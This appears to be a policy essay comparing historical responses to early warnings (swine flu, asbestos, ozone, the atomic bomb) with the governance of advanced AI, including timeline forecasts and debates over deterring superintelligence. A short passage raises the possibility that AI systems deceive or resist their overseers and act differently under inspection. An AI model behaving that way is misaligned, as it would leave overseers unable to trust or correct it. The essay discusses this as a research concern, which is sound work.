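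Investigators spent a month looking for more cases. They eventually confirmed thirteen at Fort Dix, including the death. Blood tests suggested that many more recruits had caught the virus without becoming seriously ill. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) puts the number at up to 500, and *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) puts it at more than 200. The virus could therefore pass between people, but no one found it spreading in nearby towns, at other army camps or abroad.

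David Sencer, the director of the CDC, presented these findings to his vaccine advisers on 10 March. Vaccine makers grew the virus in hens' eggs and had just finished the next season's supply. If they slaughtered the roosters that fertilised the eggs, as they usually did at this point, they could not start again for several months. Most of the advisers later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%. Nobody gave a number at the meeting, because these were personal judgements and not scientific findings. The advisers agreed that manufacturers should make vaccine for everyone.

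One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would justify storing the vaccine instead of giving it to people, but he got no answer. Sencer's staff had already rejected storage because air travel could spread flu across the country faster than clinics could vaccinate, and the vaccine took two weeks to work. That was a serious argument for vaccinating early, but it did not explain why officials shouldn't decide in advance what evidence would change their minds.

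The uncertainty disappeared as the advice moved up through the government. The advisers had mostly expected a mild illness if the virus spread at all. In his memo of 13 March, Sencer described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and mentioned the 1918 death toll near the top. Two days later David Mathews, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, told the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year. If the virus had a 2% chance of spreading and an independent 2% chance of being as severe as the 1918 flu, the chance of both was 1 in 2,500.

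On 24 March 1976, President Gerald Ford announced that the government would vaccinate the whole population against swine flu. Congress provided about $135 million, but the manufacturers would not release the vaccine because insurers refused to cover them against lawsuits. In July Ford asked whether anything had changed. Theodore Cooper, the government's senior health official, told him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Months without a new case had led most specialists to think a pandemic was becoming less likely, but the advisers had never given a numerical estimate that could be revised. If the advisers had written down 10% in March, someone might have asked in July whether the estimate should now be 1%.

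In August a mysterious illness among veterans in Philadelphia briefly looked like swine flu. It was Legionnaires' disease, but the scare helped push a liability law through Congress, and Ford signed it on 12 August. Vaccination began on 1 October. Within two weeks three elderly people with heart disease died after being vaccinated at one clinic in Pittsburgh, and several states suspended the programme, although the vaccine had not caused the deaths. Donald Millar, who ran the programme, pointed out that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans in their early seventies died every day, vaccinated or not, but he gave the public this figure only after the panic began.

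The pandemic never arrived, but more than 40 million people had received the vaccine by the time the government halted the programme on 16 December. The programme's monitoring system had detected an apparent excess of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that causes weakness or paralysis. Most patients recover, but some die. Time magazine put the number of cases linked to the vaccine at nearly 400, or about nine per million using Sencer and Millar's count of 45 million people vaccinated. Sencer and Millar maintain that the causal link remains unclear, but the US Institute of Medicine concluded in 2004 that the evidence favoured one.

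Neustadt and Fineberg wrote their account at the request of Joseph Califano, the next health secretary, who had dismissed Sencer. They found that specialists had placed too much confidence in theories built on thin evidence, that several had their own agendas, and that health officials had been too eager to make their political superiors do the right thing. Officials asked too few questions about the science and how the programme would work in practice, and they gave too little thought to the press and their own long-term credibility. The most useful criticisms are that in March the government committed itself to more than it had to decide then, and that it dealt with uncertainty in a way that left no occasion to reconsider.

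Sencer and Millar defend the decision, arguing that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact, and that the danger from the vaccine would have looked tiny beside a real pandemic. They have an obvious interest in saying so, and their claim that the CDC played down 1918 fits poorly with the memo, but they are partly right on the main point. Suppose mass vaccination would save 20,000 lives in a pandemic. At a 10% chance of a pandemic, it saves 2,000 lives on average, which easily justifies the cost of making the vaccine. If the chance has dropped to 0.1% by the autumn, the average is 20 lives, and a few hundred cases of paralysis become a strong reason not to give the vaccine. The government treated making the vaccine in March and injecting it in October as a single decision, although the case for each was different.

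### Asbestos: a century of evidence

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists heat and fire. The European Environment Agency included its history in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a collection of cases in which authorities ignored signs of harm. The main British events run as follows, according to Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, their chapter in that collection:

| Date | What people learned | What the authorities did |
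|---|---|---|
| 1898 | Lucy Deane, a factory inspector, reports that the dust injures workers' lungs | Nothing |
| 1906 | A London doctor tells an official inquiry about a patient with lung disease | The inquiry leaves asbestos off its list of industrial diseases |
| 1930 | A government study finds asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of workers with at least 20 years' service | Introduce the world's first asbestos dust rules in 1931 |
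| 1955 | Richard Doll finds ten times the expected rate of lung cancer in long-serving workers | Wait about 30 years to compensate for it |
| 1960–64 | Studies abroad and in Britain link asbestos to mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen | Revise the rules in 1969 without taking cancer into account |
| 1982 | A television documentary follows a woman dying of mesothelioma | Tighten exposure limits and license contractors |
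| 1998 | Evidence on all types of asbestos has been building for decades | Adopt a full ban, which takes effect in 1999 |

An asbestos worker whose case was described in 1906 had told his doctor that ten people were working in his room when he started and that he was the only one still alive, but nobody checked. The doctor said that factories now took more trouble over dust, so the disease was less likely to occur. In the same year, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in an asbestos textile factory. In 1917 the British factory department decided that there was too little evidence for further action, yet by 1918 American and Canadian insurers were refusing cover to asbestos workers. The danger was legible to insurers well before it was legible to regulators, because insurers only needed to know that these workers were a bad risk, while regulators would have to justify new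 rules.

Historians disagree about how much the authorities should have understood. Bartrip argues in *Too little too late* that there were only isolated references to the danger before the late 1920s, that no compelling medical evidence existed, and that stringing those references together relies on hindsight. This is a fair point about 1898, when a report from one inspector among many could not have seemed as important as it does now. But the evidence was weak partly because nobody collected it. Deane wrote that convincing proof would require comparative death statistics, and Gee and Greenberg think that long-term surveys of workers were possible at the time. Bartrip's argument is also weaker for the period after 1930, when the government had its own study of 363 workers, and most of the delay came in that period.

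Lung cancer caused by asbestos typically appears 20 to 25 years after a worker is first exposed, and mesothelioma after about 40. Someone who started work under the improved conditions of 1931 might develop lung cancer in the early 1950s, so Doll could say little in 1955 about whether the improvements had worked. By the time the answer came, factories had reduced the dust again, and managers could say that the figures described conditions that no longer existed. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna", and it allowed each generation to believe that its own exposures were safe.

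The diseases' slow onset cannot explain why inspectors brought only two prosecutions under the 1931 rules in 37 years, or why the rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process when the insulation workers who cut and fitted the material often breathed more dust. Money explains some of this weak regulation. The profits of Turner Brothers, a large British producer, peaked at nearly £9 million in 1965, while the costs of illness fell mostly on workers, their families and the health service. Parson sees this as the usual pattern with new technologies, whose benefits come quickly and go to particular people, while the harms come late and fall on the public at large.

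Some respected medical writers also thought asbestos was worth its dangers. It prevented fires, and *The Lancet* argued in 1967 that it could save more lives than it could possibly endanger. As late as 1990, Murray maintained in *Asbestos*, a chronology in a medical journal, that the material still had uses if industry controlled it properly. Gee and Greenberg reply that *The Lancet* badly underestimated the toll and gave little evidence that asbestos was irreplaceable. Some American oil refineries had used mineral wool for insulation since the 1940s, and by the 1970s substitutes existed for most purposes. These substitutes spread slowly because asbestos was cheap and its producers' cartels worked against them.

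Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch estimate that asbestos will have claimed 52,600 victims in the Netherlands between 1969 and 2030, and that a ban in 1965, when most experts accepted the link with mesothelioma, would have spared about 34,000 of them. The Netherlands banned asbestos 28 years later, in 1993. The study was done for Greenpeace, and any such figure depends on assumptions about what people would have used instead. Even if the true number is half as large, a ban in 1965 would have spared about 17,000 people illness or death.

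### What they knew and what they could control

Across the cases, whether institutions acted was only loosely related to how well they understood the threat. The asbestos column describes 1965, when governments could have banned asbestos but none did.

| | Ozone, September 1987 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Swine flu, March 1976 | Asbestos, 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Basic chemistry accepted, cause of the hole disputed | Conjectured | Familiar for flu in general | Link to disease accepted, biology unclear |
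| Source | A few gases from a few producers | Known types of experiment | One virus, found in one camp | Dust in factories, buildings and nearby homes |
| Size | Forecasts that kept changing | Unknown | Anything from nothing to a repeat of 1918 | High disease rates in workers, total toll unknown |
| Timing | Decades | Unknown | Next winter, if at all | 10 to 40 years after exposure |
| Evidence | Models, laboratory work and measurements | Expert judgement | Thirteen cases and blood tests | Independent studies in several countries |
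| Remedy | Production cuts, substitutes on the way | Pause, then containment | Vaccine | Dust control, substitutes for some uses |
| Control conditions | Good, and improving | Very good | Good for making vaccine, poor for delivering it | Poor |

Institutions did not need full understanding to act. Biologists stopped experiments because they feared a kind of accident that nobody had ever observed, and governments agreed to halve CFC use while scientists were still arguing about the ozone hole. Good understanding did not guarantee action either. By 1965, any health ministry could have read how asbestos killed people, which workers it killed and roughly how long it took.

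Knowing a threat's source and a remedy for it seems to matter more for early action than knowing its size or date. In all three cases of early action, officials or scientists could say where the danger came from and what someone should do about it, but had no reliable estimate of either its size or its date. Because they knew the source, they knew whom to regulate or what to make a vaccine against, and because they had a remedy, they had something to order. Asbestos also had a known source and a workable remedy, so these evidently did not guarantee action.

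The GW Regulatory Studies Center distinguishes failures to detect a danger from failures to act on a known one. With asbestos, institutions first failed to detect the danger and later failed to act on it. More research would have helped in 1906, when one clerk with a list of former employees could have tested the patient's story. By the 1960s, the main problem was a lack of inspectors, penalties and political will, which more studies would not have addressed.

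Much of the difference comes from how much control institutions had. The NIH could withhold grants from a biologist who ignored its guidelines. Only a few companies produced CFCs, and they could profit from the replacements. Asbestos was harder to control because it had thousands of users, a workforce that depended on it, and companies that bore little of the harm it caused. The swine flu programme had the president's support and money from Congress, which made it easy to start and very awkward to stop. Strong control can therefore do harm when institutions understand the threat poorly.

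In both the ozone and recombinant DNA cases, people expected to be wrong and arranged to change the rules, tightening them for CFCs and loosening them for gene splicing. Their better results did not come from better forecasts. This approach is close to what Collingridge meant by corrigible decisions. The swine flu programme had no such arrangement, although Alexander had more or less asked for one. Britain first revised its asbestos rules after 38 years, and Parliament had set no date for a review.

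A vivid comparison can also make a danger look more legible than it is. During the 1976 swine flu scare, officials in Washington could easily picture the 1918 influenza pandemic, and Mathews sent colleagues a new book about it. The comparison gave them a mechanism, a death toll and a season, but all three came from a different outbreak. Asbestos had no such vivid image until 1982, when a television crew filmed a dying woman, although the statistics had been available for decades.

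### How far four cases can take us

These cases are famous because something dramatic happened or because the response became a model. They include real dangers and false alarms, and quick and slow responses, but not false alarms that officials rightly ignored, which must be common but are rarely written about. Nobody can say how often it would have been right to heed every early warning without knowing how many inspectors' reports in 1898 described dangers that came to nothing. A reader who knows only the asbestos case will conclude that officials should always heed such warnings.

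Knowing the outcome also affects these judgements. If swine flu had killed 100,000 Americans that winter, historians would probably praise Sencer for his foresight, even though he would have known the same things in March. Asilomar has a reputation as sensible caution partly because nothing went wrong, which Parson concedes may have been luck. Several of the people who wrote these accounts also took part in the events. Sencer and Millar were defending their own programme, and Gee had visited asbestos factories as a trade union safety adviser.

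Three of the cases also come from the same fifteen years and depended heavily on the US government, two of them on the same department, so they are not independent tests of how institutions in general behave.

Even the greatest success, the response to ozone depletion, depended on luck. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, Paul Crutzen noted that industry might have used bromine instead of chlorine in its compounds. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently and does not need the extreme cold of the Antarctic. If industry had used it, he thought, there would have been an ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before chemists knew enough to explain it.

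## How does the strategic picture of advanced AI differ from that of nuclear weapons?

Officials today know less about advanced AI than their predecessors knew about the atomic bomb. By the end of August 1945, officials knew how the bomb worked, which country had it and what it did to a city. They understood it far better than later officials understood swine flu or the ozone hole, yet they could not agree on how to control it. With advanced AI, nobody can point to a single mechanism of harm, private companies do most of the development, and forecasts of when the most powerful systems will arrive differ by decades.

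### From a chain reaction to a bomb

In September 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then living in London, thought of a nuclear chain reaction. If an atom gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could set off two more atoms, then four, and so on. About 80 doublings would reach most of the atoms in a kilogram of uranium, though Szilard did not yet know that uranium was the element he needed. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Although he understood the mechanism, he could not have told a minister what to look for or when to worry.

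Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom at the end of 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. According to the letter, such a bomb might destroy a port if carried there by boat but might be too heavy for an aircraft. Roosevelt appointed a committee, whose first grant for experiments was $6,000.

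Seven months after the letter, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. The true figure is tens of kilograms, which an aircraft could still carry. In their memorandum, they also predicted deadly radiation and heavy civilian casualties, and saw no real defence except the threat of retaliation in kind. A strategic picture is an account of who could cause what harm, by what means and when, and who could prevent it. Frisch and Peierls had most of one by March 1940, but secrecy kept it from nearly everyone else.

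Nobody had an equally clear idea of what to do about the bomb after the war. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021) describes how the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating. Bohr thought he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but Roosevelt mainly concluded that Bohr might be a security risk. That September, two senior American science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, advised that other countries could catch up within four years.

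### The Baruch Plan

The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 ended any doubt that the atomic bomb worked. Scientists, newspapers and the State Department soon supported plans for international control that would have sounded naive a year earlier.

A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal completed the most detailed scheme for international control of atomic energy in March 1946, with consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The consultants thought that inspecting national programmes would never be enough, so they wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every activity with military potential, while countries kept their power stations. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that none would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in the last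 stage. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that enforcement would have relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, so the plan depended on Soviet cooperation.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, but Baruch did not want simply to deliver someone else's plan. On 14 June 1946 he told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). His version removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters, promised swift punishment for violators, returned mining to private industry and called for a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, keep the veto and punish violations under their own laws.

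In December ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The United States had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947. By 1959 the world's stockpile exceeded 10,000, including hydrogen bombs. According to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the commission was gone by 1952, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, was much weaker than the authority Oppenheimer's group had imagined.

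### Why a clear danger did not produce agreement

Each side could see how the other's proposal would put it at a disadvantage. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with: American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. The first step of Baruch's plan would have made it reveal both while the United States kept its bombs and could still walk away. Gromyko's plan shifted the risk to the United States, which would have had to disarm before any inspections took place.

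Inspectors thorough enough to rule out a secret Soviet bomb would also have learned where to aim an attack on Soviet factories. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any inspection scheme that would have given the United States enough information without the Soviet Union seeing it as a threat to its existence.

American officials also misjudged the timing, even though they had Bush and Conant's estimate. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought Soviet uranium was too poor and Soviet industry too backward to build a bomb soon. The Soviet bomb test in August 1949 surprised most American intelligence and military planners. Many of them had not worried much about an arms race because they expected the United States to stay ahead for a decade, and few were looking further than that.

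Most people wrongly believed that an "atomic secret" would let the Soviet Union build a bomb if it leaked. Scientists repeatedly explained that the basic physics was public and that the hard part was industrial, but this had little effect. Experts made mistakes too. Oppenheimer's group hoped that mixing in another isotope would make reactor fuel useless for bombs but still usable in power stations. Other scientists criticised the idea almost at once, and it did not work out.

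Zaidi and Dafoe think better understanding would not have saved the plan, and call its failure "overdetermined". Stalin was committed to building his own bomb and would not accept foreign inspectors, while Truman's administration had lost whatever hope it had by mid-1946 and continued largely for propaganda. They concede that this is a single case, and that historians know far less about Soviet decisions than American ones. But more facts about the bomb would not have changed what either government wanted. In Parson's terms, knowledge conditions were good but control conditions were poor, because the only remedy that matched the danger needed a rival's consent.

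### The bomb and AI compared

| | Nuclear weapons, 1945–49 | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism of harm | Blast, heat and radiation | Several candidates, including misuse, accidents and loss of control |
| Purpose | War, with civilian power as a hope | Almost any mental work, including military work |
| Developers | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Scarce inputs | Uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips and the electricity to run them |
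| Visibility of progress | Mines, plants and test explosions | Large data centres, but not what the models in them can do |
| Attribution | Very few possible attackers | Many possible users |
| Could it act as an adversary? | No | Possibly |

The difference in purpose makes most of the other differences worse. A government that gave up atomic weapons in 1946 would have lost a weapon and uncertain hopes of cheap power. Zaidi and Dafoe note that AI already matters to the whole economy, so strict controls would disrupt far more people. They also doubt that AI's military value levels off. A country that can certainly retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from more warheads, but a country with a good AI system may still gain a great deal from a better one.

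Chips are the closest thing AI has to fissile material. Very few factories can make the most advanced ones, and a large training run needs tens of thousands of them in buildings that use as much power as a town. Governments can therefore count them, but inspectors can't tell what a chip is for by examining it. Bomb-grade uranium differs measurably from ordinary power-station fuel, while the same chip can train a tutoring program or a tool for breaking into computers. A trained model is also a file, so a thief can copy it, which is impossible with plutonium.

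Progress in AI is also harder to detect. A nuclear test releases radioactive debris, and American aircraft picked up traces of the first Soviet test within days. An AI laboratory that reaches an important capability may show no outward sign of it and may not even know. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, explains that models can now spend extra computing time reasoning before they answer. A model that fails a task with a small computing budget may succeed with a larger one. The only way to find out is to test the model with the larger budget, and a still larger one could always be tried.

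Attacks involving AI are also harder to attribute than nuclear attacks, for similar reasons. A government hit by an atomic bomb in 1950 would have had few suspects, but one hit by a cyberattack that an AI system helped plan might have thousands, and could not easily tell how much the AI contributed.

AI may also change the balance of power indirectly, by speeding up research on other military technologies. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, so that by 2040 the field has made a century of progress at the old pace. The United States is building twelve new missile submarines whose value depends on staying hidden, and they could become easy to find long before they wear out. Officials watching for dangers from AI would therefore also have to track progress in sonar.

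The last row of the table has no nuclear counterpart. Nuclear weapons can go off by accident, but they do not learn or behave differently when inspectors are present. Some researchers fear that AI systems could deceive or resist the people in charge of them, though this is hard to demonstrate in advance. If these researchers are right, AI systems are themselves possible adversaries, and no treaty between governments would bind them.

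AI is easier to deal with than nuclear weapons in some respects. Much of the research is public, whereas the Manhattan Project was secret. Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other and had less starkly opposed interests than Truman's America and Stalin's Russia. Nobody could rehearse a nuclear war, but developers can run a model thousands of times in a closed test before releasing it.

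No event has demonstrated the danger of AI as Hiroshima demonstrated that of nuclear weapons. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures and found that none felt able to predict how AI would change security or claimed to know the best course of action. Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general, described decision-makers torn between claims that AI will end humanity and claims that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Another interviewee said that officials had enough information but no visceral sense of what it meant. Pruet and colleagues want AI companies to supply the missing technical facts, as nuclear scientists did in the Cold War. That would help, but unlike the nuclear scientists of 1946, the companies own and sell the technology they would be describing.

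### Nobody agrees on the date

In the 1940s, estimates of how long the Soviet Union would take to build an atomic bomb ranged from four years to some indefinite time well beyond the period planners were considering. Forecasts for AI vary more widely, partly because forecasters are predicting different events.

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and advances very quickly. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, its forecasters Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every four to four and a half months. The group's main milestone is the "automated coder", a system that could do all the programming at a leading AI company. Its forecasters expect one around the end of this decade or sooner.

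The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The institute's definition is demanding, since the AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Someone who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%.

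If a system wrote all of a company's software but negotiated worse than a good lawyer, it would meet the first definition but not the second. So both forecasts can be right, although people who expect an automated coder by 2030 usually expect the rest to follow much sooner than 2050. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Kokotajlo's record is also mixed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who disagree with him on almost all of this, write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that his 2021 predictions about the technology proved "eerily accurate" and that his predictions about its social effects mostly did not.

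The gap matters because safeguards take time to build. If they take ten years and the dangerous systems arrive in 2030, work should have begun in 2020. If the systems arrive in 2050, a government could wait until 2040 and learn a great deal in the meantime.

### Mutual sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think that fear between rivals already provides some protection. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they claim that if one great power tried to build an AI system that could dominate the others or might escape control, its rivals would threaten to sabotage the project. Knowing this, each side would hold back. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They argue that the great powers are already approaching such a standoff, and that it could be stable if governments maintained it.

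The sabotage would escalate in steps. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists cyberattacks, tampering with a model's training and, in extreme cases, the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. It agrees that the world may end up in this situation by default, but says that stability requires each side to see enough of what the other is doing and to be able to stop it. Governments could work to improve both this visibility and the ability to intervene.

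Critics doubt that either condition holds. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned of extinction from AI, argues that the threat has no clear line to enforce and no good way to monitor one. It also questions whether sabotage could deny a rival progress. Losing a data centre sets a project back, but the researchers keep their knowledge, and copies of the model may exist elsewhere. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) raises a similar objection about monitoring.

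The nuclear comparison is weakest on timing. Under mutual assured destruction, a government retaliates after an attack it can hardly fail to notice. Under MAIM, it must strike before its rival achieves a breakthrough, based on a judgement of how close the rival is. If its intelligence service can date the breakthrough only to within two years either way, it must strike two years before its best estimate to be safe, and may then be attacking a project that was four years from success. American estimates of when the Soviet Union would have the bomb were less accurate than that, even though the Soviet Union needed mines and reactors to build it.

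Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that states will feel the impulse to sabotage whether or not anyone approves of it, and that the right measures could turn it into a stable form of deterrence. MIRI agrees that states will feel this impulse, and so does *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which points out that great powers in such a position have sometimes started preventive wars. It remains unproven that any measures could make the resulting deterrence stable. The impulse to attack is a reason to want a stable arrangement, but it is little evidence of whether one is available.

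On this view, the last chance to deter superintelligence comes during its development, possibly before anyone outside the laboratory has used the system. Governments would have to agree on red lines and build ways to watch each other now, because waiting for public evidence of superintelligence would leave them too late to deter it.

### Nuclear winter instead of nuclear war

In *Today's AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack of Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation argue that AI is better compared to nuclear winter than to nuclear war. They object to a widely signed 2023 statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, because they think comparing AI to a sudden exchange of missiles encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. In a nuclear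 winter, smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight, and crops fail even in countries that were never bombed. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack see AI as a similar disturbance that spreads unpredictably through interdependent systems, and they think it has already started, with disinformation, polarisation and fake media.

The history of nuclear winter supports their argument better than the examples do. Scientists first described the effect in the early 1980s, almost forty years after Hiroshima, so Baruch and Gromyko negotiated over nuclear weapons without knowing about what may be the weapons' deadliest consequence. If people could miss so large an effect of a weapon whose danger was so clear, a list of AI's harms drawn up today is probably missing something large too.

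The examples Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack chose are more doubtful. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that AI manipulation of elections had not materialised by 2025, although many people had predicted it was imminent. Emotional attachment to chatbots and the delusions that some users developed, however, surprised nearly everyone. These observations support the idea of unpredictable cascades but undercut the chosen examples. Nuclear winter also needs a nuclear war to set it off, whereas a gradual loss of trust has no single triggering event to prevent.

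Policymakers therefore have no single date to work back from. Governments should already be acting on the harms they can see and studying how these might combine, because the situation could get steadily worse without ever crossing a threshold for "catastrophic AI".

### A technology that spreads slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, and to take about as long. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for the World Bank, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". Even if laboratory progress does not slow down, companies must first turn a model into a product, people then have to learn to use it, and organisations have to rearrange their work and sometimes get the law changed. Each stage can only go so fast, and a more capable model does little to speed up the last two. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century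 technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are well known.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which makes a tool available, from diffusion, which is people using it for something that matters. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Surveys found that most American doctors used AI, but much of that was dictation. The share who asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These numbers are already old for this field. Narayanan and Kapoor say that OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in 2025 sharply increased the use of reasoning models, so habits can evidently change quickly when a company changes the default setting.

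Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, described the same friction. He told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it.

If harm comes from use, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, most of the chances to prevent it come after a model exists. Governments then have time to observe and adapt, and they can do more good by making society resilient than by trying to forecast superintelligence. Collingridge would have been more worried about waiting. A technology becomes entrenched as it spreads, so slow diffusion helps governments only if they act early in the process.

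oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. A fair test is to ask who needs to adopt the technology before it becomes dangerous. Electricity had to reach millions of homes and factories to transform the economy. An AI system that does AI research needs one customer, the company that built it, and that company has every reason to reorganise itself around the system as fast as it can. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that self-improvement would not produce superintelligence, because the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the machine and better design cannot remove them. They also admit that their thesis might be wrong, that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself, and that in that case they would probably be wrong altogether rather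 than by a few years.

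## Why are some AI threats hard to demonstrate in advance?

If someone could show step by step how superintelligence would cause a catastrophe, much of the argument about it would end. Einstein and Szilard could at least give Roosevelt a material and a mechanism. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that nobody should expect a proof of this kind, either for or against the danger. He gives three reasons, which he calls "persuasion paradoxes":

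- If people can describe a route to extinction in detail, it does not take superhuman intelligence to find it.
- A convincing argument that a danger is real will probably lead people to avert it.
- The best evidence for a route to extinction would be a set of working instructions, which nobody should publish.

### Danger from something cleverer than us

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Nielsen gives the most weight to the point about superhuman intelligence. If a critic asks for an example of what superintelligence might do, a worried researcher might describe an engineered disease. The critic can fairly answer that people might make one without superintelligence. If the researcher says instead that the machine would think of something nobody has thought of, the critic can fairly answer that this is not an example.

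The paradox applies much less to carrying out a plan than to finding one. People might fully understand a plan but be unable to execute it because it needs a million experts working together in secret, or ten years of work done in a week. A researcher can describe that sort of threat today, even though carrying it out would require a machine with superhuman speed or numbers.

People can also predict a result without predicting the steps that lead to it. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster knows that he will lose, though not which moves will beat him. He knows this because strong players have beaten weak ones in many recorded games. There is no such record of contests between people and superintelligence, so the comparison makes the danger easier to imagine but doesn't show how likely it is.

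### Warnings that cancel themselves

Nielsen imagines someone in the early 1940s publishing a convincing argument that a nuclear bomb would set fire to the atmosphere, which would have made governments much less likely to build one. He sees a milder version of this effect in climate policy. Use of renewable energy has recently grown by about 15% a year and use of fossil fuels by a few percent at most, which he credits partly to fear of climate change.

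The warning "this will happen unless we act" can be true even if everyone acts, but a warning that worked looks just like a false alarm afterwards. If governments had banned CFCs in 1975, there might never have been an ozone hole, and manufacturers could have said ever since that the chemists exaggerated. People are then less likely to believe the next warning. As Nielsen (2025) observes in *ASI existential risk*, many people who dismiss the danger from AI are thinking of earlier panics over population growth and the Y2K computer bug.

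The paradox also takes for granted that people act on strong arguments. The history of asbestos suggests that they often don't.

### Instructions nobody should publish

Verifiable instructions for a cheap antimatter bomb would prove that such bombs are possible, but would also let readers build them. Even a hint can help people work out a dangerous design. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a bomb was so simple that he did not want to describe it. After McPhee published the remark, at least two people worked out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because the nuclear material is so hard to get.

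Nielsen followed his own advice when he cut a discussion of particular viruses from the published text of a January 2026 talk, even though all of it was public knowledge. He expects critics to call such warnings vague if he leaves the details out and irresponsible if he includes them.

Some detailed warnings have done good. Until recently, some scientists were working towards "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of the normal ones. Many of them then published an article in *Science* explaining that immune systems might not recognise such organisms, and gave up the work. They could explain the danger safely because it is much easier to understand why a mirror bacterium would be deadly than to make one. Publication is most dangerous when understanding a threat is almost enough to carry it out, as Nielsen fears would be true of a recipe for ruin.

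Researchers can produce evidence without publishing instructions. They can show the details to a few officials in confidence, or run a controlled trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work.

### Can anyone refute a claim without details?

A crank could give the same reasons for offering no details. Critics can't check a claim that never includes any, and its supporters can explain away every request for evidence. Nielsen quotes an AI investor who complained that the "doomers" never describe convincingly how things will go wrong, and says he understands the frustration. He also concedes that the paradoxes would hold even if the worry were "total baloney". They hinder sceptics too, because ruling out one route to disaster doesn't rule out routes that nobody has imagined.

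The paradoxes are a good reason not to become much less worried when nobody supplies details of a danger, but they give no reason to become more worried. Suppose someone puts the chance that a danger is real at 10%, and that a false danger would never produce a detailed public account. If a real danger would produce one 80% of the time, the lack of an account should cut the estimate to about 2%. If the paradoxes are right and a real danger would produce one only 5% of the time, the estimate should stay just below 10%. Raising it to 50% would require other evidence.

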